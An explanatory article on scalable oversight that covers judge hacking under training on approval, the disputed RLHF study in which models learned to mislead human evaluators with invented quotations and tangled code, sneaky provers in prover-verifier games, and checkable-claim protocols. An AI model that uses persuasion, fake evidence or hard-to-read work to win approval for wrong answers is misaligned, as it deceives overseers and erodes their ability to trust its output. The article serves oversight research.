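# Oversight designs that reduce dependence on being convinced by AI arguments

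## How an AI's argument can win approval for a wrong answer

Overseeing an AI model means deciding whether to approve the answers, plans or finished work it produces. The overseer may be a person or another AI model. When the overseer knows the subject as well as the model does, this is ordinary checking. Researchers call the harder case, in which the model is more capable at the task than the overseer, scalable oversight. The overseer then relies on the explanation that comes with the work, such as the steps of a proof or a summary of what a program does. Because the same model wrote both the work and the explanation, a model that explains well can win approval for work that is wrong.

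Approval can serve as a reward during training and as permission afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that scores well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to imitate those ratings, and use its output as the score. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the rating. After training, someone gives permission by letting an agent run a command, merging its code, or clearing the model for release. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage, from learning preferences to auditing systems and monitoring them in use. A mistaken permission lets one bad action through, while a mistaken reward also makes similar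 answers more likely in future.

Some tasks need no judgement of this sort because a program can check the answer exactly, either by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known one or by running code against tests. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) separates these tasks from proofs, open-ended answers and most of the behaviour that safety researchers care about, which have no such checker. For those, developers use learned rewards and model judges, which a model can learn to exploit during training.

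### When an argument is evidence

A convincing argument supports a claim only to the extent that the argument would have been less likely to appear if the claim were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. With belief written as odds,

odds after the argument = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of meeting a convincing argument if the claim is true, divided by the probability of meeting one if it is false.

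Suppose an overseer thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and the model produces a convincing argument for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Out of 100 such claims, 60 are true, and 54 of those come with a convincing argument, as do 12 of the 40 false ones. Seeing a convincing argument therefore raises the overseer's belief to 54 out of 66, or about 82%.

Suppose the model becomes as good at arguing for false claims as for true ones, so that 90% of both come with a convincing argument. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and belief should stay at 60%. An overseer who still moves to 82% is treating the model's skill at arguing as evidence that the claim is true. If that overseer approves every well-argued claim, 36 false claims out of the 100 get through, up from 12. Weak arguments also stop being informative. Under the original rates, an unconvincing argument should have lowered belief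 to about 18%, but under the new rates it should leave belief at 60%.

Each individual argument may look the same after this change. The likelihood ratio is a property of the process that generates the arguments, so an overseer who sees one persuasive argument cannot tell from it how persuasive the same model would have been for the opposite conclusion. A model that argues fluently for its sincere mistakes (if a language model can be sincere) has the same ratio as a model that deceives on purpose, so the calculation does not depend on whether the model is lying. An overseer can learn the ratio from past claims whose truth later became known, provided the model still argues as it did then. Otherwise, the overseer has to change the procedure so that false claims become harder to support, or base approval on something besides the argument.

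### Measuring wrongful approval

Experimenters can measure counterparts of both probabilities in the likelihood ratio by taking questions with known answers, hiding those answers from the overseer (called the "judge" in experiments), and recording the verdicts. The false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge approves. The rate of rejection of correct answers is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Judge accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Influence on approval is how much the way someone argues a claim changes its chance of approval, with the truth of the claim held fixed.

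Accuracy is the figure that papers report most readily, but it can hide how often a judge approves wrong answers. It averages over right and wrong answers in the proportion the model produces them. If a model is right 95 times in 100 and the judge approves everything, the judge's accuracy is 95% and its false acceptance rate is 100%. With a better model, the same judge would have even higher accuracy, because fewer of the answers would be wrong. For this reason, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tracks its judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four combinations of verdict and truth and is less distorted when one kind of answer dominates.

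A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether its errors are approvals of wrong answers or rejections of correct ones. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared several model judges with human annotators on batches of 100 answers and found agreement of 85% to 95%. In every disagreement, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted. The judges had the reference answer, which probably explains much of this pattern. A judge without it could also score 85% but make all its errors by approving wrong answers.

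Experiments on persuasion need a baseline in which nobody contradicts the model, and the usual one is consultancy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) defined it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of them right. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of them, assigned at random, so half of all consultants argue for the wrong answer. The judge may question the consultant for as long as seems useful before deciding. In their experiment, the questions were about short stories that only the consultant had read, and the consultant could quote brief passages. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. A model trained on approval may drift into defending wrong answers, and consultancy makes it do so half the time.

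In one experiment with human consultants, judges averaged 74% accuracy, but dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. To reach that average, the judges must have been right in roughly 88% of the honest sessions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explicitly computes consultancy accuracy as the mean of accuracy with correct consultants and accuracy with incorrect ones. By that measure, a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, the same as one who guesses at random. The paper's error analysis of failed consultancies counts 14 in which the judge went along with an incorrect consultant who had offered no plausible evidence, and 74 in which the judge could not get the key evidence out of the consultant.

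*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5, which argued to non-experts about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy was 51.25% before the consultation and 48.75% after it, a difference well within chance. The average could stay flat even if many judges were persuaded, some towards the right answer and others away from it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) counted changes in each direction separately. Among judges who began with mainstream beliefs, 22.9% of judgements went from right to wrong under consultancy, compared with 8.6% when two models argued opposite sides. Because the truth of each claim did not change between judgements, these reversals come close to directly measuring influence on approval.

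### How training on approval produces judge hacking

Training a model on a judge's approval can teach it to argue for wrong answers. For each question, the model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Whether an answer is correct affects training only through the judge's scores. When the model can solve the problem, a right answer will often score best, and training works as its designers hoped. When the model cannot solve it, every answer is wrong, but the judge still scores some higher than others, and the algorithm reinforces those. Over many rounds, the model learns to produce outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. This judge hacking requires no plan or motive on the model's part, only repeated selection by a fallible judge.

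Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the accounting down. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the false acceptance rate. The judge's overall acceptance rate is then

acceptance = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

If t, the share of correct answers that are accepted, is already close to 1 and the model is not learning to solve more problems, acceptance can rise only if f, the share of wrong answers that are accepted, rises. Acceptance can exceed accuracy (a) by at most 1 − a, so the potential for hacking is greatest when the model is usually wrong.

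Zhou had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without a reference solution, and train on the ones it accepted. Acceptance rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The judge accepted about 65% of wrong answers before training and about 91% after, while accepting 96% of right answers both times. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" from this judge therefore fell from 1.5, which is weak evidence that an answer is right, to about 1.07, which is almost none. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose slightly, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the model's wrong answers after training. However, Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by forcing the model to answer in a format that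 suppresses its reasoning. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to roughly 0.1.

Choosing the most convincing of several answers can have a similar effect without any training, which matters when approval serves as permission. Zhou took 16 attempts at each of 120 programming problems and let the judge pick. The judge's acceptance exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20 when it saw one attempt and by 0.59 when it chose from 16, while the pass rate on hidden tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. An overseer who asks for many proposals and approves the most convincing one is in the same position.

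*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a more systematic set of runs. Wang took two very small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, taught them the format on 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school problems, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on about 5,500 more problems. The reward came from a judge model that did not change during training. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution, but no reference answer, and output yes or no on whether the final answer was correct. Wang tested 12 pairings of model and judge, and measured accuracy on 200 problems kept out of training.

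In the experiment that paired the 0.5-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the judge's acceptance of answers to those 200 problems rose from 0.57 to 0.91 over 150 training steps, while accuracy on the same problems fell from 0.33 to 0.25. Wang had set the judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers at the start of training. At that point it also accepted 26.5% of wrong answers, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as in the worked example above. Late in training it accepted 86% of wrong answers, so the ratio was at most 1.16, even if the judge accepted every right answer.

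Most of the hacked answers are orderly but wrong solutions, with no trick phrases. One, from the 1.5-billion-parameter model under a 7-billion-parameter judge, answers a question about how many pictures three children draw in total. The first draws 5, the second 3 more than the first, and the third 20 more than the second. The solution correctly works out 5, 8 and 28 and sets out the sum, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge accepted this solution with a score of 0.82.

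Across the 12 cells, no model gained more than 0.04 in accuracy on the held-out problems, and the judge's acceptance rose in all 11 cells where Wang recorded it. Under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 0.09 while acceptance reached 1.00. Under a stronger 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 0.47 to 0.58 and accuracy held at 0.33. Wang tested whether the speed of hacking depends on the judge's own quality or on the capability gap between judge and model. In two comparisons chosen in advance, hacking occurred sooner in the cell where the judge was further ahead of the model, which counts against the gap as the explanation. But 12 cells were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

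The results also call for caution because the models are tiny by current standards, Wang tested only one task, and the judges answered in a single word without reasoning first. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by about 5 points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter model showed no detectable gain. The striking figures come from the smaller model, so the judge is responsible for the rise in false acceptance but not necessarily for the lack of improvement. Wang also discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the computations and drafted the manuscript under his direction.

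Larger models show the same pattern with one difference. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics against a weaker frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model did learn at first, and its accuracy on fresh problems peaked at about 73%. Then accuracy declined while reward went on rising and the judge's verdicts tracked the truth less and less. The experimenters could see the peak because they held the right answers. A developer who trains on tasks without known answers sees only the rising reward, and has no way of telling from it when to stop. (Kenton and colleagues went on to test training against an opposing critic as a remedy.)

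*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used tasks with no exact answers to compare the scores that trained models received from their own small judge with the scores from a much larger one. Every model ended with high scores from the judge it had trained against. The larger judge's scores fell to very low levels for models whose own judge gave verdicts without reasoning, and fell less for models with a reasoning judge. The larger judge is also a fallible model, so these results show disagreement between judges rather than an error rate, but their direction agrees with the mathematics results.

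### Human evaluators and a disputed result

It is harder to establish whether the same process misleads people, because experiments with people are slow and expensive. The best-known attempt, now dated, is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models to solve programming problems and to answer questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The reward for the questions came from models of human preference. Programs were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly write simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program.

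After training, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% in the two question-answering setups, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases show a large influence on approval with correctness held fixed.

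The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often irrelevant or contradicted themselves halfway through. After training, the arguments were consistent and included invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found authoritative. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up following the logic and relied on their own few tests, which the programs passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier, more readable version had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests.

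*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, puts much of this in doubt. In the question-answering task, the reward model was not given the story that the question was about, so it had almost no basis for rewarding an argument except that it sounded right. The model being trained was given the story, but cut so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text did not settle the question in about 86–88% of cases. A model trained this way cannot learn to be right and can only learn to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the setups with the full text, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, and the reward hacking disappeared.

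The critics' correction does not isolate the cause, though. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the hacking still did not return, so missing text alone does not explain the original result. In the programming task, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had lost their endings, but they did not re-run the training. Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had cut the story deliberately, because real evaluators have no time to check long documents either and many developers cut long inputs. This fairly describes some oversight, but the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention the missing text.

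The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly models trained with ordinary RLHF respond to it. The 2024 figures are best read as the effect of rewarding arguments that the rater cannot check. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether evaluators would have judged the outputs of the corrected training run more accurately.

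## Requiring claims that the overseer can check

An overseer can read a model's argument without approving the work on that basis alone. Under the strictest rule, only passed checks count towards approval. The model may still explain its work, which may help the overseer decide where to look, but the work must pass tests that it could have failed. This rule requires checkable claims. A claim is checkable if it comes with a test that the overseer can run and that the claim has a known chance of failing if it is false.

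Unlike a persuasive argument, a test can have a fixed likelihood ratio. Suppose a true claim always passes a test and a false one passes at most half the time, whatever the model writes. One pass then has a likelihood ratio of at least 2, and ten passes, with new random choices each time, have a ratio of at least 1,024, even if the model becomes better at arguing.

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier asks for things it can check. Completeness means the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with high probability. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false claim only with low probability, whatever the prover does. Soundness limits the chance of accepting each false claim, which is a stronger guarantee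 than a low average error rate on a set of test questions.

### A protocol for a fallible human verifier

In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that never misreads a number. The protocol in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces it with a person who sometimes does.

1. The claim, and any records it refers to, stay fixed. If the model revises its answer, the overseer starts a new review.
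2. The overseer chooses a check, usually with some randomness in the choice.
3. The model responds with the material that the check needs, such as the relevant entries in a record.
4. The overseer carries out the check. If it fails, the overseer rejects the claim at once.
5. If it passes, the overseer multiplies a running evidence value, which starts at 1, by a factor fixed before the check.
6. The overseer approves the claim when the evidence value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest tolerable probability of approving a false claim. With δ at 5%, the threshold is 20.
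7. If the budget of rounds runs out before then, the overseer rejects the claim.

Rejection is the default, so a model gains nothing by stalling. A message over the length limit also ends the review in rejection. A rejected claim may still be true, since rejection means only that the overseer did not approve it.

The factor in step 5 depends on two numbers that someone must justify for each task. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the overseer carries it out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the overseer does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every bungled check passes. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

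p = 1 − c × (1 − q),

and each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/p. A check that rarely lets a false claim through earns a lot of evidence, and so does an overseer who rarely slips.

The soundness theorem covers every strategy the model might use, including strategies that adapt to the overseer's earlier questions:

probability of ever approving a false claim ≤ δ.

The proof treats the evidence value as a gambler's stake. When the claim is false, each check multiplies the stake by 1/p with probability at most p and otherwise sets it to zero, so the stake never grows on average. Because it also starts at 1 and never goes below zero, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds even if the rounds are not independent and the overseer uses the results so far to decide when to stop.

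For true claims, let r be the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate response in a given round, and K the number of rounds an error-free review needs to reach the threshold. The completeness theorem gives

probability of approving a true claim ≥ (r₁ × c₁) × (r₂ × c₂) × … × (r_K × c_K).

Soundness (rarely accepting false claims) doesn't depend on the model being honest, but completeness (usually accepting true ones) does. Each extra check makes the overseer less likely to accept a false claim, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail because of a poor response or a human mistake. The soundness target therefore sets a minimum review length, and the completeness target sets a maximum. For some tasks the minimum exceeds the maximum, so these bounds can't guarantee that a review of any length meets both targets.

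An overseer will also want to follow up on whatever looks suspicious, which gives the model some influence over what gets checked. Zhang and colleagues handle this by reserving a fixed probability for a random check in every round. The model sees the question but not whether it was drawn at random or prompted by the overseer's suspicion. If the reserved probability is 20% and the random check catches a false claim 5% of the time, then q is 1 − 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.99. The calculation leaves out the follow-up questions because, although they may well catch errors, nobody has a bound on how often. Questions that only ask for clarification provide no evidence but still use up the budget.

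### A schedule with 20 requirements

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a conference schedule that a language model wrote and claims has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet. Each session must be at a time when its speakers and room are available, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. If a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule violates the requirement that Lee's sessions don't overlap. Once the organizer draws that requirement and compares the times, the schedule fails the check no matter how the model explains it.

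Suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates one of them. The organizer draws a requirement at random, checks it, puts it back and draws again. Each draw misses the violation with probability 19/20, so the chance that n checks all miss it is 0.95 to the power n. This is 5.1% after 58 checks and 4.8% after 59, so the organizer needs 59 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting the false claim below 5%. That is more than the 20 items on the list because many draws repeat requirements already checked.

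If the organizer wrongly fails a good check 2% of the time, by misreading a time or looking at the wrong row, a correct schedule survives 59 checks with probability 0.98 to the power 59, or about 30%. An error rate that most people would consider low therefore leads the organizer to reject about 70% of correct schedules. For a correct schedule to survive 95% of the time, the organizer could make at most about one such mistake in 1,150 checks. If the organizer also misses a violated requirement 2% of the time, p rises from 0.95 to 0.951, and the organizer needs 60 passes instead of 59. Human error here reduces completeness far more than soundness.

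Repeating each failed check would prevent most of these false rejections. If the organizer rejects a schedule only when an independent second check confirms the violation, a correct schedule is accepted about 98% of the time, and the number of checks rises only to 61. But the second check may not be independent, since a person who misread an entry once may misread it again.

Drawing without repeats makes a larger difference. The chance of missing the violation after n different requirements is 1 − n/20, which is 50% after ten checks, 5% after 19 and zero after 20. With the 2% error rate in both directions, a complete pass through the list approves a false schedule about 1.4% of the time, since the organizer must miss the violation and correctly pass the other 19 requirements. It approves a correct schedule about 67% of the time. Both rates are better than those for the 59 random draws. Zhang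 and colleagues note that such an audit follows a different acceptance rule and needs its own analysis of human error.

Random checks are useful when the list of requirements is too long to finish and any fault would violate many of them. If a false claim violates a tenth of the requirements, 29 random checks bring false acceptance below 5%, whether the list has 100 items or a million. But a model trying to get a false claim approved would violate only one. The paper's example has ten sessions and 100 requirements, with an organizer who performs 90% of checks correctly. If one requirement is violated, reaching the 5% target takes 332 passed checks when every check is random, and 1,663 when only one in five is. With a budget of 20 rounds, the organizer can never approve a claim, so the rates of false and true acceptance are both zero.

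If a helper points the overseer to the violated requirement, a single check exposes the violation, however long the list is. In debate, the opponent has this role. A passed check supports the claim only to the extent that the helper would have found a violation if there had been one. The model under review cannot be the helper, because it could point to any of the 19 requirements that are met.

All of these figures assume that the list is complete, that the records are accurate, and that the bound c on human reliability holds even when the model presents accurate records in a confusing way. The checks do not establish any of these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues stress that an average success rate, measured over many people and tasks, does not establish such a bound. A persuasive model can still influence approval by making the comparison harder to carry out.

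Nobody has yet measured c for this protocol, because the paper's simulations used no human verifiers. The verifier was a second language model, which did not run prescribed checks or keep an evidence value. It used its own judgement to accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest part. On the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark, the verifier Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of the 151 correct first answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without revision, and 7 of the 47 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 24 of 96 correct answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.8, so its acceptance was no evidence of correctness. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, had a ratio of about 2 on those questions.

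The researchers also instructed Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12 of 198, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet also knew the verifier was a smaller model and was told to keep up a convincing defence. The difference could be due to chance. Both rates are low, but they cover only two styles of deception on one benchmark, and the Humanity's Last Exam result suggests that the same verifier quickly becomes less reliable on harder material. Without prescribed checks, the reliability of an acceptance varies with the task, and the overseer cannot judge it from the transcript.

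### What each kind of check leaves unverified

The number q comes from the kind of check, and so does the part of the claim that remains a matter of trust.

A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. For the formal statement, q is close to zero, since only a bug in the assistant or its setup would let a wrong proof pass. The overseer doesn't need to follow the proof or judge how convincing it is. But the assistant cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the claim the overseer cares about. For example, a model might translate "the schedule has no conflicts" into a formula that covers speakers but omits rooms, then prove the formula for a schedule that puts two sessions in one room at the same time. And if a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion can be proved from them. The overseer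 therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

Randomized tests suit claims where any error would change the results of many possible tests. The standard example is Freivalds' check from 1977, which can test a model's claim that two d × d matrices A and B multiply to give C. The verifier draws a random vector t of zeros and ones, computes B × t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C × t. If the claim is true, the two always agree. If it is false, D = AB − C has a non-zero entry, say in row j and column k. With all other entries of t fixed, switching the k-th from 0 to 1 changes the j-th entry of D × t by that non-zero amount, so at most one of the two settings can make that entry zero. A false claim therefore passes at most half the time, even if only one entry of C is wrong. In the schedule example, by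 contrast, checking one requirement at random misses a single violation among 100 requirements 99 times out of 100.

Five such checks accept a false product with a probability of at most 1 in 32. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, one Freivalds check takes about three million multiplications, while direct multiplication takes about a billion. Zhang and colleagues compare the two methods for a person with limited effort to spend on 20-by-20 matrices. Five Freivalds checks give bounds of 3.3% on false acceptance and 91% on true acceptance. A single direct multiplication is exact in principle, but the person sometimes makes mistakes, so its bounds are 6.2% and 94%, which misses the 5% target for false acceptance. These results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how demanding each method is. When they halved the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication, it also met the targets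 for both false and true acceptance. Freivalds' check cannot show that A and B are the right matrices for the problem, and its guarantee fails if the model has access to t before committing to C.

Program tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so a pass verifies the program's behaviour only on those inputs. The RLHF-trained program, for example, passed all of its evaluator's tests but failed most of the benchmark's. Tests can be used to estimate how often a program fails only if their inputs are drawn at random from those it will meet in use. A program that goes wrong on 5% of those inputs would then pass 59 tests in a row less than 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the schedule. A program that misbehaves only on one rare input would almost always pass. Zhang and colleagues therefore exclude claims about what a program does on every input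 from their guarantees, unless another method, such as a formal proof, can check them.

An overseer can easily verify a quotation by searching for it in the source. This check stops a model from inventing evidence, which the models in the 2024 study of RLHF had learned to do. But it doesn't show whether the source is correct, whether the passage is relevant to the claim, or what the model left out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives two examples. In the first, an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, which is enough to settle a question of fact. In the second, an AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The overseer can't check a judgement about a whole text from a single quotation, because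 the judgement also depends on the sentences the model chose not to quote.

The most common test in AI evaluation compares a model's final answer with a known answer, but does not check how the model reached it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined correct answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Depending on the model, they classified 8.2% to 44.1% of these answers as the result of a shortcut such as guessing, numerical search or generalising from a few cases. One problem was to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched.

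Whether such a shortcut matters depends on what the overseer is approving. Anyone can multiply the six primes, so the answer to that problem is fully verified however the model found it. But that check does not verify that the model can carry out the number-theoretic derivation the problem was meant to elicit. If the overseer is also approving the model's proofs, or its work on problems without a known answer, a record of correct final answers is weaker support than it appears. Ren and colleagues' percentages are uncertain because a panel of AI models classified the solutions. The panel agreed with human experts about 75% of the time and missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had identified. By the paper's figures, the experts had passed about a third of the solutions the panel flagged.

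### Explanations that make checking easier

Most AI explanations come with no test. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's recommendation. They measure success by complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If the person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, the person can only follow the AI or ignore it, and neither policy outperforms the better of the two working alone.

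An explanation can help a person check an AI's answer, as when the AI says whether a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. If the AI only says "yes", the person has to solve the maze to check the answer. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds. The person accepts valid paths and works only on the mazes where the AI did not draw one, so the pair can do better than either alone, even if the AI is the worse solver. A drawn path can confirm only a "yes", because a path that runs through a wall does not show that no path exists.

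Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experiments from the research literature. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, where explanations mostly listed the features that had influenced the AI, the pair did so only three times, and each time it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking and fits the thesis. It is a weak test, however, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

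They also argue that an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI really reached its answer. A path through the maze is just as easy to trace if the AI found it by luck. This seems right for a single decision, and it means an overseer can use a check without knowing whether the model's stated reasoning is its actual reasoning. Whether the two match still matters to someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on the next problem.

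Fok and Weld's thesis concerns AI systems that make mistakes. It needs a stricter standard for a model that selects its explanations to win approval, because an explanation can make honest errors much easier to catch while leaving deception nearly as hard to catch. In one variant of their maze example, the maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit would not help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would. A person can easily check that each drawn path is open and compare the lengths. But a deceptive model could get the wrong exit approved by drawing a needlessly long route to the nearest one, and the person would have to search the maze to notice.

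Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured what happens when people rely on explanations instead of checking. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each about facts in Wikipedia. Half the claims were true and half false, and they came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten retrieved Wikipedia passages, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, or both. The model is long outdated, but the experiment is still useful because it separates the claims that the explanation got right from those it got wrong.

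| What participants saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and they took one minute per claim with an explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it agreed with it 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. Across all claims, people with explanations would have scored slightly better by always copying the model's verdict, which was right 78% of the time. Many participants said they trusted an explanation because it quoted the passages, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

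Participants who saw both the passages and the explanation could have checked one against the other, and they took slightly longer than those who saw only the passages. But on claims with wrong explanations, their accuracy was 43%, not significantly better than that of participants who saw only the explanation. With 16 people in each condition, the study was too small to detect small differences reliably, but it gives no evidence that showing a source beside a persuasive explanation is enough. The overseer needs a rule that bases approval on the source. When participants instead saw explanations for both sides, they were misled less often, but they also lost much of the benefit in cases where the original explanation was right.

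People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that showed it was true. Better models contradict themselves less often, so wrong explanations from current systems are likely to be harder to catch unless people check the content.

### Training a model to give answers that a weaker one can check

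If explanations help only when they make checking easier, developers can try to train models to write explanations that are easy to check. In prover-verifier training, a strong model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which used two models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The larger model's initial training used roughly a thousand times as much computation as the smaller's.

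Training alternates between the two. The verifier first learns to predict whether solutions are correct, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning in one of two roles, which its instructions assign at random. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts. Write v for the verifier's score, and let the solution "fit the role" if it is correct for a helpful prover or incorrect for a sneaky one. The reward follows two rules:

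- any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not, whatever their scores;
- among solutions that fit the role, a higher v earns more.

The helpful prover therefore gets no reward for a convincing wrong answer. This is the main difference from the judge-hacking experiments in the previous section, where the reward was based only on the judge's approval and the judge never changed. Here the sneaky prover continually searches for the verifier's weaknesses, and its successes are used to train the next verifier.

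The sneaky solutions grew subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the experiment, includes two sneaky answers to this problem. In the first round, the prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then stated that 5 times 9 is 36. In the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it multiplied 3 by 5 to get Shawna's age and arrived at 75, an error that someone checking only the arithmetic would have missed.

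Kirchner and colleagues had people judge the solutions under time limits. A prover trained only to be correct, without a verifier, solved the most problems, but OpenAI reports that evaluators made nearly twice as many errors on its solutions as on those of the less optimised model. With prover-verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, so making solutions easier for a small model to check also made them easier for people to check. But people judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately. The procedure also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, because the verifier learns from each round's tricks and the human evaluators do not. An overseer who reads the solutions benefits only if the deployed model is playing the helpful role.

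Kirchner and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover gives its best response, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution from anyone. The proof assumes that the prover could be any function and that the players reach this equilibrium. The experiment could only measure soundness against a limited set of attacks. Training made the verifier harder to fool, but unlike Freivalds' check, the verifier has no known limit on how often it accepts wrong solutions. Training also requires known answers, so the method teaches a style of solution on problems that someone can already mark. The developer must hope that this style and the verifier's skill carry over to problems that nobody can mark.

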